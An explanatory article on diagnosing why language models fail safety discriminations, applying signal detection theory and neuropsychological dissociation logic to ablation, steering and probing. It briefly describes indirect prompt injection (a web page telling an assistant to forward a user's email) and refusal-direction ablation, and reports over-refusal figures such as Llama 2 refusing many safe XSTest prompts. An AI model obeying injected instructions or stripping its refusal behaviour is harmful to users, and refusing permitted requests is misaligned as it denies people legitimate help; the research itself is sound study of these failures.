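# Diagnosing why a model fails a safety discrimination: what neuropsychological dissociation methods can and cannot show

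## What is a safety discrimination, and in which ways can a model fail one?

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of human writing to generate text one small piece at a time. Companies that offer these models to the public train them further to answer most requests and refuse a few, such as a request for help poisoning someone. The model must therefore respond differently to cases that differ in what is safe to do, even when they look much alike. To make a *safety discrimination* is to tell two such kinds of case apart. A model fails one when it gives both kinds the same or nearly the same response.

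A model's output can show that it failed but not why, since two models may refuse the same harmless question for unrelated reasons. Neuropsychologists have faced a similar problem since the nineteenth century. When a patient can no longer read aloud after a stroke, for example, the examiner has to work out which part of the reading process is damaged. Their main tool is the dissociation, a pattern in which damage impairs one task and spares another. Researchers can look for dissociations in language models by deliberately switching off chosen parts. Whether such patterns explain a failed safety discrimination depends on the possible explanations, of which there are at least four.

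### Three examples

The simplest case is a harmful request paired with a harmless one in similar words. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones in vocabulary, and 200 unsafe prompts that differ from the safe ones by small edits. For example, asking how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program, is safe, but the request becomes dangerous if "a Python process" is changed to "a person". Other safe prompts use violent figures of speech, ask for the definition of a crime, or concern events inside a video game. Results varied across the models of that year. Meta's Llama 2, running with its original system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before the user's message), refused 38% of the safe prompts outright and another 21.6% in part. It refused outright 24 of the 25 prompts that put violence in an explicitly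 safe setting. Those models are long out of date, though researchers still use the paired prompts.

A true statement and a false one also call for different behavior. A model asked about combining two medicines should confirm a true claim and reject a false one, even though the two sentences may differ only by a "not". Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found evidence that large enough language models compute whether simple statements are true and represent the result internally in a simple form. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, described one way training on ordinary text could produce this. If true statements tend to occur near other true statements, a network that separates true from false predicts the following words better. Their small test network memorized individual facts first and learned to separate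 true from false in general only much later.

The third example concerns who is giving an order. A user asks an assistant to summarize a web page, and the page contains an instruction to forward the user's email to a stranger. Only the user has the authority to direct the assistant. This attack is called *indirect prompt injection*, which *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) defines as instructions inside external content influencing the system although their source has no legitimate power over it. The model has to distinguish commands from data by their source, because the same sentence can be a command when the user types it and data when a web page contains it. This is hard because, as *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains, trusted instructions and outside data enter the model as a single sequence and pass through the same processing, with no hard boundary between them.

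### Parts of a language model

Some vocabulary is necessary for what follows, and most of it appears in a survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Locate, Steer, and Improve*. A model breaks text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and each token occupies a *position* in the sequence. For every position the model keeps a long list of numbers, which it updates in a series of steps called *layers*. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model whose weights anyone can download, has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers at each position. Each layer adds something to what is already there:

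x(l+1) = x(l) + a(l) + f(l)

Here x(l) is the list of numbers that enters layer l, a(l) is the contribution of *attention*, which brings in information from other positions, and f(l) is the contribution of a *feed-forward* block, which works on each position alone. An *internal state* is the list x at a given layer and position. The *readout* is the further computation that turns that state into an answer.

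A list of 3,584 numbers is also a point in a space of 3,584 dimensions, and a property of the text often corresponds to a *direction* in that space. The further a state lies along the direction, the more strongly the property is present. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) subtracted a model's average state over harmless prompts from its average state over harmful prompts, separately for each layer and each position after the user's instruction. They then kept the direction that best suppressed refusals when removed and best produced them when added, while changing as little else as possible. A model can hold more properties than it has individual units by using directions that are nearly, but not exactly, at right angles, which is called *superposition*. As a result, a single unit may respond to several unrelated things.

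Four operations on internal states come up often. The first is the *probe*, a simple classifier, usually a weighted sum with a cut-off, that a researcher trains on internal states to see whether some property can be decoded from them. A successful probe shows that the information is there in usable form, but not that the model uses it. The result can also depend on which layer the probe reads. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a probe trained on plain factual statements separated true from false almost perfectly from layer 4 onward. On negated statements, the same probe sorted true and false exactly backwards at layers 4 to 10, but this reversal disappeared in the middle layers.

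*Ablation* removes or neutralizes part of a model's internal activity. A researcher sets a unit to zero or to its average value, or subtracts from a state x its component along a direction r of length one, which leaves x − (x·r)r. *Steering* adds a multiple of a direction to the state, giving x + αr, where α sets the strength. *Activation patching* replaces a state in one run with the state from another. For example, a researcher could run a model on a request to kill a person, copy the state at one layer and position, insert it at the matching place while the model processes a request to kill a Python process, and check whether the model refuses.

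### Poor sensitivity and a badly placed criterion

Before looking inside a model for the cause of a failure, one needs to know what went wrong in its output, and the refusal rate alone does not show this. A model that refuses many harmless requests may be unable to tell them from harmful ones, or it may tell them apart quite well but refuse too readily. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for observers who must report a faint signal, distinguishes these two failures. It assumes that each case produces some amount of evidence, expressed as a single number, and that the observer responds whenever this number exceeds a threshold. The evidence follows one bell curve for cases that contain the signal and another for cases that do not. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the two curves in units of their spread. The *criterion*, c, is the position of the threshold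 relative to the midpoint between them.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied the theory to refusals. An unsafe request is the signal, so the refusal of an unsafe request is a hit and the refusal of a safe one is a false alarm. With H for the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and FA for the share of safe ones:

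d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance on the bell curve. For example, z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The formulas can be derived by setting the midpoint between the two curves to zero, so that the curve for safe requests centers on −d′/2 and the curve for unsafe requests on +d′/2. Applying z to the share of each curve above the threshold c gives z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(FA) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting the second from the first gives d′, and adding them gives −2c. A negative c means readiness to refuse, and a positive c means reluctance.

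Suppose Model A refuses 90% of unsafe requests and 40% of safe ones, while Model B refuses 97% and 62%.

| | H | FA | z(H) | z(FA) | d′ | c | Correct, with equal numbers of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.28 | −0.25 | about 1.5 | about −0.5 | 75% |
| Model B | 0.97 | 0.62 | 1.88 | 0.31 | about 1.6 | about −1.1 | 67.5% |

Models A and B are almost equally good at discriminating safe from unsafe requests, but Model B refuses more of both. Model B therefore looks safer on a benchmark of only unsafe requests and worse on overall accuracy. Changing the refusal threshold would not improve either model much. With Model A's sensitivity, the best threshold gives about 78% correct when safe and unsafe requests are equally common. Refusing 97% of unsafe requests and only 5% of safe ones would require a d′ of about 3.5, and changing the threshold does not raise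 d′.

The formulas assume that the two curves are equally wide. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) sets out the version of the theory for unequal widths. Suppose the curve for safe requests is only 0.8 times as wide as the curve for unsafe ones. If Model A became more willing to refuse until its false-alarm rate reached 62%, and nothing else changed, its calculated d′ would fall from about 1.5 to about 1.4. A small change in d′ can therefore come from a shift in the threshold alone. Measuring the widths requires hit and false-alarm rates at several thresholds, which graded confidence ratings can provide.

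Gupta and Tanwisuth used the equal-width formulas to find out what system prompts change. They tested 13 models under eight families of system prompt, each with its own priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests, asking for clarification or relying on evidence. They wrote each family's prompt at three levels of clarity. A vague prompt only named the priority, an explicit one specified when it applied, and the fullest version also included instructions for doubtful cases. The requests stayed the same throughout. The ten models with public weights received 850 requests, 600 of them unsafe, from XSTest and HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests.

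The prompts mainly shifted the criterion. Effect sizes here are partial η², the variation a factor explains divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation. Prompt family had an effect of 0.286 on the criterion and 0.080 on sensitivity. The effects of clarity were 0.188 and 0.014, and the effect on sensitivity was not statistically significant. The average criterion, c, fell from 0.553 under the prompts that favored answering to 0.302 under those that favored refusing, and it fell in all 13 models. Sensitivity varied little between prompt families (2.46 under the answering prompts, 2.25 under the evidence prompts) but a great deal between models. So if a developer rewrites a system prompt and the model refuses more dangerous requests, it probably also refuses more harmless ones. Röttger and colleagues had found the same trade-off three years earlier, when a protective system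 prompt made a Mistral model comply less with unsafe prompts but raised its outright refusals of safe ones from 0.8% to 9.6%.

There is less evidence for the strongest models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Gupta and Tanwisuth tested on only 28 to 30 requests each because of cost. When they restricted all 13 models to the same 28 requests, the contrast remained, at 0.215 for the criterion and 0.060 for sensitivity. The absolute values of d′ for these three models are less trustworthy, because only eight of the 28 requests were unsafe. Even with no errors, a single pass through eight unsafe and 20 safe requests gives a d′ of only about 3.6 under their correction, which adds a half to each count of refusals and one to each number of requests. Repeating the same requests under other prompts raises this maximum but adds no new cases.

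A more basic limit, which Gupta and Tanwisuth acknowledge, is that they measured how well refusals separate the two kinds of request, not whether the model recognizes harm. Their analysis counts every response other than a refusal as a failure to refuse, including a clarifying question or a safe alternative. If a model responds to a request for a weapon with advice on conflict resolution, that counts as a miss.

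The criterion shifts with things that have no bearing on harm. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, found that attaching an empty picture to a request clearly shifted the criterion in 17 of 22 model settings, and left d′ unchanged in 11. The criterion can also reflect a preference for a particular word. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, studied a related decision, whether a situation warrants an action, and reversed some questions so that "No" meant acting. In four of the 16 models they tested this way, most of the apparent reluctance to act was a preference for the word "No".

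The same work by Dong and colleagues shows why the separation matters in practice. On a test of when to call an outside tool, two models had nearly equal balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely called the tool and the other called it on most examples, so advice that would help one would harm the other. Steering a third model, Mistral-24B, raised its rate of calls from 37% to 55% and moved the criterion, c, from 0.39 to −0.13, while its accuracy fell by about three points. Sensitivity rose instead with training on correct answers, which also moved the criterion. A badly placed criterion is thus fairly easy to change, while poor sensitivity is harder to fix, and the right way to fix it depends on where the discrimination fails.

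### Four faults behind poor sensitivity

A discrimination can fail before the model has done anything. In the fault of *missing information*, nothing available to the model distinguishes the two cases. For example, a hospital pharmacist and a man planning to kill his brother might type the same question about the lethal dose of a painkiller, word for word, with no earlier conversation. Because the input is the same, the probability of each response is also the same. The model must therefore refuse the two people equally often, so H equals FA and d′ is exactly zero for this pair. No training can change that. The remedy is to give the model something that differs between the two cases, such as a verified professional account, a record of the conversation, or an answer to a clarifying question (though the man may lie). The web page with the hidden order also has this fault if the surrounding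 software removes every sign of where each passage came from.

A model can also fail because of an *unlearned feature*, which means that the input distinguishes the cases but the model has no internal state that tracks the difference. Suppose that, after a model's training has ended, drug users start calling a dangerous new opioid by an invented name, and a new soft drink goes on sale under another invented name. Requests for the two contain different words, but the model represents both only as requests for an unfamiliar product, and it answers both. The developer has to teach the model the difference, for instance by training it on pairs of requests that show which name belongs to which substance.

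In that definition, an internal state tracks the difference only if it varies with harmfulness in a regular way, across new wordings and new examples, so that a simple readout could use it. Finding some difference in state is not enough, because different words produce different internal states from the very first layer, so some state always differs between the opioid and the soft drink. The readout has to be simple because a sufficiently powerful classifier could learn to identify harmful requests from a state that merely preserves the text, and the distinction would then come from the classifier rather than the model. Zhang and colleagues give the same warning about probes in their survey, noting that some learn the task without uncovering anything the model had represented.

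In an *unread representation*, an internal state tracks the difference, but the model's answer does not depend on it, depends on it too little, or depends on it in the reverse direction. For example, a model's middle layers might separate questions about video games from questions about real violence without error, while its refusals depend only on whether the word "kill" appears. Changing the state that marks the video game would then leave every refusal unchanged.

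Llama 2's refusals at least suggest something like this. Asked how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty, it declined to explain how to harm a person "whether in a video game or in real life". The response mentioned the video game setting, but the setting did not change the decision. This is weak evidence, since a model can repeat a phrase without representing what it implies. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence from medicine. It reports a trained probe that ranked a hazardous patient message above a harmless one 98.2% of the time, while the model's own answers caught 45% of the hazards.

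The repair for an unread representation is to connect it to the model's answer, or to use a probe's output to trigger an alarm directly. Connecting it can be difficult: the most successful steering that Basu and colleagues tried on this model corrected 24% of the missed hazards but disrupted 6% of the correct detections. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, likewise warn that a probe may separate instructions from data without showing how to change the model's state so that its next action changes.

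Finally, a model can have an *entangled representation*, in which the same state tracks both the relevant difference and another property, so neither can be used or changed alone. Suppose a model has one direction for danger, and the score along it rises by one for harmful intent and by one for violent wording. A question about baking bread scores 0. The request to kill a Python process scores 1 because its wording is violent, though its intent is harmless. A politely worded request for a way to make an elderly aunt's heart medicine fail also scores 1, because its intent is harmful. An open request for help with a stabbing scores 2. If no other state separates the two properties, the model cannot treat the Python question and the aunt request differently. It refuses both if the refusal threshold is below 1 and answers both if the threshold is above 1. Ablating the direction removes the response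 to wording and to intent together. The repair is to train the model on data in which the two properties vary independently, with many violent-sounding innocent requests and mild-sounding harmful ones, which encourages it to represent them separately.

The criterion, or decision threshold, is part of the readout, so misplacing it is a readout fault, but a different one from leaving a representation unread. A misplaced criterion cuts the scale at an unhelpful point, but the responses still separate the two kinds of case as well as before, so d′ is unchanged. When a representation goes unread, d′ falls because some or all of the separation inside the model is lost before it reaches the answer.

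All four faults can lower d′, so d′ alone cannot be used to identify which of them is present. Model A's figures could also come from a mixture of cases. Among 100 pairs of requests, for example, 40 might consist of two identical requests, both of which the model refuses. In the other 60 pairs, it might refuse 50 of the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones. This again gives H = 0.90 and FA = 0.40, although the model makes no false alarms when the two requests differ. A fault therefore belongs to a particular model and a particular set of cases, and the same model may well have different faults on different slang, topics or languages. Telling the faults apart requires further tests that alter the input, probe the model's internal states or intervene on them.

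A wrong guess about why a model fails can lead to training that doesn't fix the problem. If a developer mistakes missing information for an unlearned feature and trains the model to refuse more questions about painkillers, it will refuse pharmacists as often as poisoners, because the training moves the criterion while d′ stays at zero. A developer who mistakes an unread representation for an unlearned feature will teach the model what it has already learned. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from mathematics that shows how easily this second mistake can happen. The original model solved 42% of a set of competition problems, and a version with further training by trial and reward solved 75%. But the original model solved 78% when only the first two tokens of its reply were fixed (a full stop with two line breaks,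 then the word "Okay"), which suggests that it could already solve most of the problems without the further training.

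## What does a double dissociation show, and when can a single shared resource imitate one?

Damage to the temporal lobes on both sides of the brain impairs visual discrimination, the ability to tell things apart by sight. In 1955 the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber asked what else one would need to know before concluding that the temporal lobes specialize in vision. He argued that it would not be enough to show that the same damage spares another ability, such as telling things apart by touch, because both abilities might depend on the temporal lobes and vision might be more easily impaired.

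Karl Lashley described such a case in rats in 1930. Rats that had learned a complex maze lost the habit after the destruction of any part of the cortex, provided the lesion exceeded about 15% of it. Rats that had learned a simpler maze kept the habit after losing as much as half of the cortex. A 30% lesion would therefore abolish the complex habit and spare the simpler one, although no part of the cortex was dedicated to either. Similarly, Chater and Ganis (1991) note that many people who walk normally can hardly run, because running demands more of the same legs and lungs.

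If one task is merely harder than another, damage should never impair the easier task and spare the harder one. Teuber therefore proposed looking for a second patient, with a lesion elsewhere, who showed the reverse pattern, impaired touch with normal vision. He called the two patterns together a *double dissociation*. His definition required different lesion sites because he wanted to know where in the brain each function was. Cognitive neuropsychologists, who study the organization of the mind, later dropped that requirement. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) explains that they use the pattern to argue for separate mental components, wherever in the brain they are.

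Two patients with memory disorders, HM and KF, show how the argument works. In the 1960s most psychologists believed that new information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. HM had lost parts of both temporal lobes to surgery. He could still repeat six digits forward and five backward, but he could not commit new events to long-term memory. This fitted the accepted theory, because the surgery could have removed something that long-term memory needs and short-term memory does not. KF, who had a severe injury to the left side of the head, showed the opposite pattern. After hearing two digits he could recall only the first, yet he scored normally on a test of learning pairs of items. When Elizabeth Warrington described this possibility to her colleague Tim Shallice, he called it "theoretically impossible". KF's case moved opinion toward theories in which information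 can enter long-term memory without going through the short-term store for spoken material.

KF's case alone contradicted the accepted theory. HM's case was consistent with that theory, but it matters because it rules out another explanation of KF's, that repeating digits is the more delicate task and any memory damage affects it first. A dissociation is thus only as informative as the theories it excludes. Chater (2003) similarly argues in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* that even one dissociation can be strong evidence if a whole class of theories cannot reproduce it.

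### Three assumptions, and how language models meet them

Davies sets out three assumptions behind this kind of reasoning. The first, *modularity*, is that the normal mind has components, or modules, that contribute somewhat independently to performance. The second, *subtractivity*, is that damage removes or weakens components but adds none and does not reorganize the rest. The third, *universality*, is that all healthy people have the same components. Without universality, we could not combine the evidence from HM and KF, because the two men's memories might have been organized differently even before their brain damage.

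Language models satisfy universality unusually well, because a researcher can copy a model exactly, damage each copy in a different place, and know that the copies were identical beforehand. The researcher can also test the undamaged original on the same questions. Neuropsychologists rarely have such a baseline, and Davies describes a dispute about reading in which the lack of one was central. Some patients with damaged knowledge of word meanings still read irregular words aloud correctly. To explain this, David Plaut and colleagues suggested that people differ, before any injury, in how much they rely on meaning when they read. Max Coltheart called the explanation circular and unfalsifiable, because nobody had tested these patients before they fell ill. With a language model, a researcher could run that test on the original. But universality is guaranteed only for copies of the same model,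 since two models from different training runs may do the same task with different components.

Subtractivity holds for ablation in the sense that the other weights stay as they were and the model learns nothing new unless someone trains it further. A patient, by contrast, may have had months to develop ways around a problem. But later layers can sometimes make up for a missing contribution within a single run, which is called self-repair. Davies notes that a workaround built from intact components does not violate subtractivity. It can still hide the damage, so a good score after ablation does not prove that the ablated part was irrelevant. A bad score can also mislead if the ablation produces an internal state unlike any that the later layers received in training.

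The experiment is usually meant to find out whether a language model has modules for the tasks in question. Ordinary training doesn't require such modules, and even where they exist, they may not occupy separate units. Coltheart pointed out that if the mind had separate modules but the brain mixed them together physically, almost any injury would affect all of them, and cognitive neuropsychology "would get nowhere". Superposition, the sharing of units among properties, creates this problem in language models. Ablating a direction instead of a unit may avoid it, if the researcher has found the right direction.

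### Resource artifacts

A double dissociation was supposed to rule out the explanation that one task is merely harder. In his 1988 book *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure*, Shallice showed that whether it does depends on how one defines a double dissociation. Suppose that both tasks use a single component, which provides an amount r of some resource, and that damage reduces r. Each task then has a *performance/resource curve*, a function g(r) that gives the score at each level of the resource. The curves can have different shapes, but a task never improves when r falls. A *resource artifact* is a dissociation that arises from the different shapes of these curves, without separate mechanisms.

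Shallice's analysis separates two patterns, which Davies labels DD1 and DD2:

- **DD1:** Patient A does significantly better on Task I than on Task II, and Patient B does significantly better on Task II than on Task I.
- **DD2:** Patient A does significantly better than Patient B on Task I, and Patient B does significantly better than Patient A on Task II.

DD1 compares each patient's two scores with each other, while DD2 compares the two patients on the same task. A single resource can produce DD1 if, for example, the score on Task I holds steady under moderate damage to the resource and then collapses, while the score on Task II falls in direct proportion to the resource.

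| | Resource left | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 70% | 95 | 70 |
| Patient B | 30% | 20 | 30 |

Patient A does 25 points better on Task I than on Task II, and Patient B does 10 points better on Task II than on Task I, so DD1 holds if these differences are reliable. But Patient B does worse than Patient A on both tasks, by 75 points on Task I and 40 on Task II. Both patients have the same kind of damage, and Patient B has more of it.

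A single resource cannot produce DD2. If Patient A beats Patient B on Task I, then g_I(r_A) > g_I(r_B), which is possible only if r_A > r_B. If Patient B also beats Patient A on Task II, the same reasoning gives r_B > r_A, which contradicts the first result. For example, suppose Patient B had scored 20 on Task I but 85 on Task II. A score of 85 on Task II would require 85% of the resource, which is more than Patient A has, and Patient B should then have scored at least 95 on Task I.

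A double dissociation that meets both DD1 and DD2 is called a *cross-over double dissociation*. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, contrasts it with the weak kind, which a single resource can imitate, and also describes a classic double dissociation between two reading disorders. Patient KT read every regular word and every invented word correctly but only 47% of irregular words, such as "pint". Patient WB read 90% of real words but could not read even the simplest invented ones. A difference in how much general reading ability each patient had cannot easily explain both patterns.

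DD2 also has the advantage of not requiring comparable scores on the two tasks. If the examiner made Task II easier and everyone's score on it rose by 30 points, Patient A would score 95 on Task I and 100 on Task II, and Patient B would score 20 and 60. Both would now do better on Task II, so DD1 would disappear even though the patients had not changed. Rescoring does not affect DD2 as long as it keeps the patients in the same order on each task. This matters for safety tests because ten percentage points on a benchmark of violent requests need not mean the same as ten points on a benchmark of fraud.

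Many neuropsychologists prefer *classical* dissociations, in which the patient's better score is within the normal range and the worse one is below it. But this requirement cannot replace DD2. Suppose normal scores start at 90 on both tasks. Patient A scores 99 on Task I and 89 on Task II, while Patient B scores 60 and 91. Both dissociations are classical, but the patients differ by only two points on Task II, which could be chance. A single resource could explain these results if losing enough of it to lower Task I from 99 to 60 leaves Task II at about 90.

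### What a cross-over leaves open

Ruling out a single resource still leaves explanations in which neither task has a module of its own. Davies describes a system in which two modules, M1 and M2, contribute to both tasks in different proportions. Suppose the score on Task I is 0.8 × M1 + 0.2 × M2, and the score on Task II is 0.2 × M1 + 0.8 × M2, with each module at 100 when healthy. Halving M1 gives 60 on Task I and 90 on Task II, and halving M2 gives 90 and 60. From this perfect cross-over we can correctly infer that the system has more than one part, but it would be wrong to call M1 the module for Task I, because destroying M1 would also reduce the Task II score by a fifth.

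Shallice gave an example that involves no distinct modules. One patient with a scotoma, a blind patch in the visual field, might see perfectly at 9 degrees from the center of gaze but not at 15 degrees, while another patient shows the reverse. Together they form a cross-over double dissociation, yet the cells that respond to the two locations belong to one continuous map, not two separate systems. The same could happen in a language model whose internal states represent kinds of harm along a continuum. A lesion at one point on the continuum might impair how the model handles requests about knives but not poison, and a lesion at another point might do the reverse, even though the model has no separate module for either.

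The parts that differ between two tasks may also be very small. Chater points out that one person may be allergic to prawns and another to peanuts, although the same digestive system processes both foods and only a few chemical steps differ. Damage to such steps could produce an arbitrarily extreme double dissociation even if the two tasks shared almost all of their machinery.

In another of Chater's examples, the tasks use the same parts to the same degree and differ only in their backup strategies. People normally use their legs and right hand both to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit. Someone with an injured right hand can pick fruit with the left but cannot write well with it. Someone with injured legs can write sitting down but cannot reach the fruit. These injuries doubly dissociate the tasks without revealing any difference in how healthy people perform them. In *Double Dissociation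 and Isolable Cognitive Processes*, Chater and Ganis systematically damaged a simple electrical system whose construction they knew, to test whether double dissociations would reveal its modules. They concluded that double dissociations in an arbitrary modular system typically will not reveal its modules.

### When more of a resource helps one task and harms the other

The proof that a single resource cannot produce DD2 assumed that losing some of that resource never improves performance on either task. Safety tests can easily violate this assumption. If Task I is refusing unsafe requests and Task II is answering safe ones, a model that refuses more readily does better on Task I and worse on Task II, so lesions that only move the criterion, c, can produce a cross-over. The scores below follow from the equal-width formulas of signal detection theory.

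| | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 2 | 0 | 84% | 84% |
| Lesion A | 2 | −1 | 98% | 50% |
| Lesion B | 2 | +1 | 50% | 98% |
| Lesion C | 1 | 0 | 69% | 69% |

Lesions A and B satisfy both DD1 and DD2, but they only move a threshold in opposite directions and leave d′ the same as in the intact model. A researcher might wrongly conclude that the model has one module for recognizing danger and another for recognizing innocence.

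Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, argued that a single process can imitate both single and double dissociations. They proposed a stricter test, *reversed association*, which requires a non-monotonic relation between the two tasks, meaning one that changes direction. Kadlec and van Rooij (2003), in *Beyond Existence*, define it as requiring both that the two scores rise or fall together between one pair of conditions and that one score rises while the other falls between another pair, which may share a condition with the first.

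The table contains a reversed association. From Lesion A to Lesion B, one score falls and the other rises, but from the intact model to Lesion C, both fall. A single process could explain the contrast between A and B if it helped one task and harmed the other, but the two scores would then always move in opposite directions. Both fall under Lesion C, so something else must have changed. The test correctly shows that two quantities vary, in this example sensitivity and the criterion, but it does not identify them.

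Dunn and Kirsner drew a stronger conclusion, that the processes behind a reversed association must be functionally independent, meaning that neither determines the other. Kadlec and van Rooij disproved this with a counterexample. Suppose the score on one task is the sum of two processes, p₁ + p₂, and p₂ always equals −(p₁)². The first process then determines the second, and the score is p₁ − (p₁)², which rises until p₁ reaches 0.5 and then falls. If the score on the other task always rises with p₁, the two scores move together at first and then in opposite directions, which is a reversed association. Independence does follow if all the relations run in the same direction, including the one between the processes. But under that assumption, a plain cross-over is already enough to rule out a single process.

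When testing for a double dissociation, it is safer to compare d′ for violent requests with d′ for fraud requests than to compare refusals of unsafe requests with answers to safe ones, because a shift in the criterion leaves d′ unchanged as long as the equal-width assumption holds. If one lesion lowers d′ for violence more than a second lesion does, and the second lowers d′ for fraud more than the first, the result is evidence about discrimination and not only about readiness to refuse.

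### Differences that arise by chance

All of these patterns require real differences between scores, which are hard to establish from the little data a single patient provides. By a common convention, a score counts as impaired if it is more than two standard deviations below the average of healthy people. A patient who scores 1.9 standard deviations below average on one task and 2.1 below on the other would be classed as normal on the first and impaired on the second, even though the two scores are nearly the same.

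John Crawford, Paul Garthwaite and their colleagues proposed requiring a significant difference between the patient's two scores as well. They compare this difference with the differences that healthy people show between the same two tasks. In a version from 1998, the statistic is

t = (z_I − z_II) / √[(2 − 2r)(n + 1)/n]

Here z_I and z_II are the patient's scores in standard deviations from the average of n healthy controls, and r is the correlation between the two tasks among those controls. The correlation matters because a given gap between the scores is more unusual when healthy people tend to do equally well on both tasks. With 20 controls and a correlation of 0.6, scores of −1.9 and −2.1 give a t of about 0.2, far below the 2.09 needed for significance at the 5% level. Scores of −0.2 and −2.6 give a t of about 2.6, which is significant. Crawford and Garthwaite later published an improved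 version, the Revised Standardized Difference Test.

In *Evaluation of criteria for classical dissociations in single case* (2005), they also measured how often the different criteria go wrong. When a patient had equivalent deficits on both tasks, the conventional criteria very often indicated a dissociation, while their own criteria kept the error rate acceptable. *Simple dissociations for a higher-powered neuropsychology* proposes that a dissociation logically requires only a significant difference between tasks, so a patient need not fall below the normal range on either. Simulations showed that this makes real dissociations easier to detect. But it doesn't protect against resource artifacts, because two patients with significant differences in opposite directions still establish only DD1.

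A similar test for a language model needs a different control group, since there is no population of healthy copies that vary among themselves. One option is to make many random lesions of about the same severity and measure the gap each one causes between scores on the two tasks. A lesion at a chosen site would count as selective only if it caused a larger gap than nearly all of the random lesions did.

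### Varying and matching the damage in language models

Researchers can measure performance/resource curves in a language model, whereas neuropsychologists can only guess at them because a patient usually has one lesion of one size. To weaken a unit direction r gradually, researchers can replace each state x with x − β(x·r)r and raise β in steps from 0, which changes nothing, to 1, which removes the direction completely. Testing both tasks at every step shows whether one fails sooner than the other.

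Comparing such sweeps at two sites can also reveal a cross-over that a single comparison would miss. Suppose that increasingly severe lesions at site X give scores on Tasks I and II of 95 and 70, then 60 and 50, then 20 and 30, while a severe lesion at site Y gives 10 and 35. The lesion at Y gives lower scores on both tasks than the mildest lesion at X, so it looks like more of the same damage. Compared with the most severe lesion at X, however, it gives a lower score on Task I but a higher score on Task II, which is DD2. If the two scores always rose and fell together across lesions at both sites, one resource would be enough to explain them.

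The two lesions should therefore do about the same amount of overall damage. Removing equal numbers of weights does not achieve this, because some weights matter far more than others. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, used a measure based on the model's predictions. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far ablation has changed these probabilities:

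D = Σ q(w) ln[q(w)/p(w)]

p(w) is the probability of token w before the ablation, q(w) is its probability afterwards, and the sum runs over all tokens. D is zero if nothing has changed. If there were only two possible tokens and their probabilities moved from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 each, D would be about 0.51. Saldaña Ulloa averaged D over the positions of the tested words and used the average to compare lesions of similar severity.

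Some people lose the ability to read but can still write, while others lose the ability to write but can still read. In a July 2026 study, Saldaña Ulloa looked for a counterpart to this well-known double dissociation in small open models. "Comprehension" meant giving the correct written form a higher probability than a competing form, and "production" meant writing the correct form when always choosing the most probable next token. He removed one attention head (a part of an attention layer), one whole attention block or one feed-forward block at a time, and measured the damage to each ability. He then withdrew both of the indices he had calculated from these measurements.

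The first index was meant to show whether a particular lesion damaged one ability more than the other. Calculating it required putting the two damage scores on a common scale and subtracting one from the other. But a few lesions were far more harmful than the rest. In GPT-2, the largest damage to production was more than a hundred times the median. Even after a rescaling designed to resist extreme values, the variance of one score was forty times that of the other, so the difference between them mostly reflected the more variable score. Saldaña Ulloa tried three versions of the index. Each had a correlation between −0.88 and −0.97 with the total size of the lesion, and each identified the most destructive lesions as the most selective.

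He removed this problem by replacing each damage score with its rank among all the lesions. The covariance of x − y with x + y equals the variance of x minus the variance of y, and ranks have equal variances, so the difference in ranks no longer correlated with total damage. But a difference in ranks cannot exceed 1 on the scale he used, and with several hundred lesions, chance alone produced differences as high as 0.96, so a real effect could hardly stand out. A cross-over between two lesions needs no common scale, because it compares damage within each task, but among several hundred lesions some pairs will still cross over by luck. A researcher can check for this by choosing the pair on one set of questions and testing it again on another.

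For the second index, Saldaña Ulloa pooled all the lesions and tested whether damage to comprehension and damage to production were correlated at matched severity. They were in all three models he tested, with rank correlations between 0.22 and 0.48, but this result came largely from how he had defined the scores. The comprehension score was a − b and the production score was a − c, where a is the log-probability of the correct form, b is that of its competitor, and c is that of the model's most probable token. If a lesion lowers a by 2 and leaves b and c alone, both scores fall by exactly 2, whether or not the model uses a common mechanism for the two abilities. Changes in a accounted for 96% of the variation in production damage and 57% of the variation in comprehension damage. When he removed a from both scores, the correlation shrank to 0.13 and was only marginally significant. When he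 instead used regression to remove the influence of a, the remaining correlation was indistinguishable from chance.

Safety researchers could easily make the same mistake. Suppose they measure refusal of violent requests and of fraudulent requests by the probability that the response begins with "I'm sorry". A lesion that makes the model less likely to begin with this phrase will lower both scores, even if the model still distinguishes harmful from harmless requests of each kind and refuses the harmful ones in other words. Matching lesions by KL divergence does not help, because both scores still depend on the probability of the same phrase.

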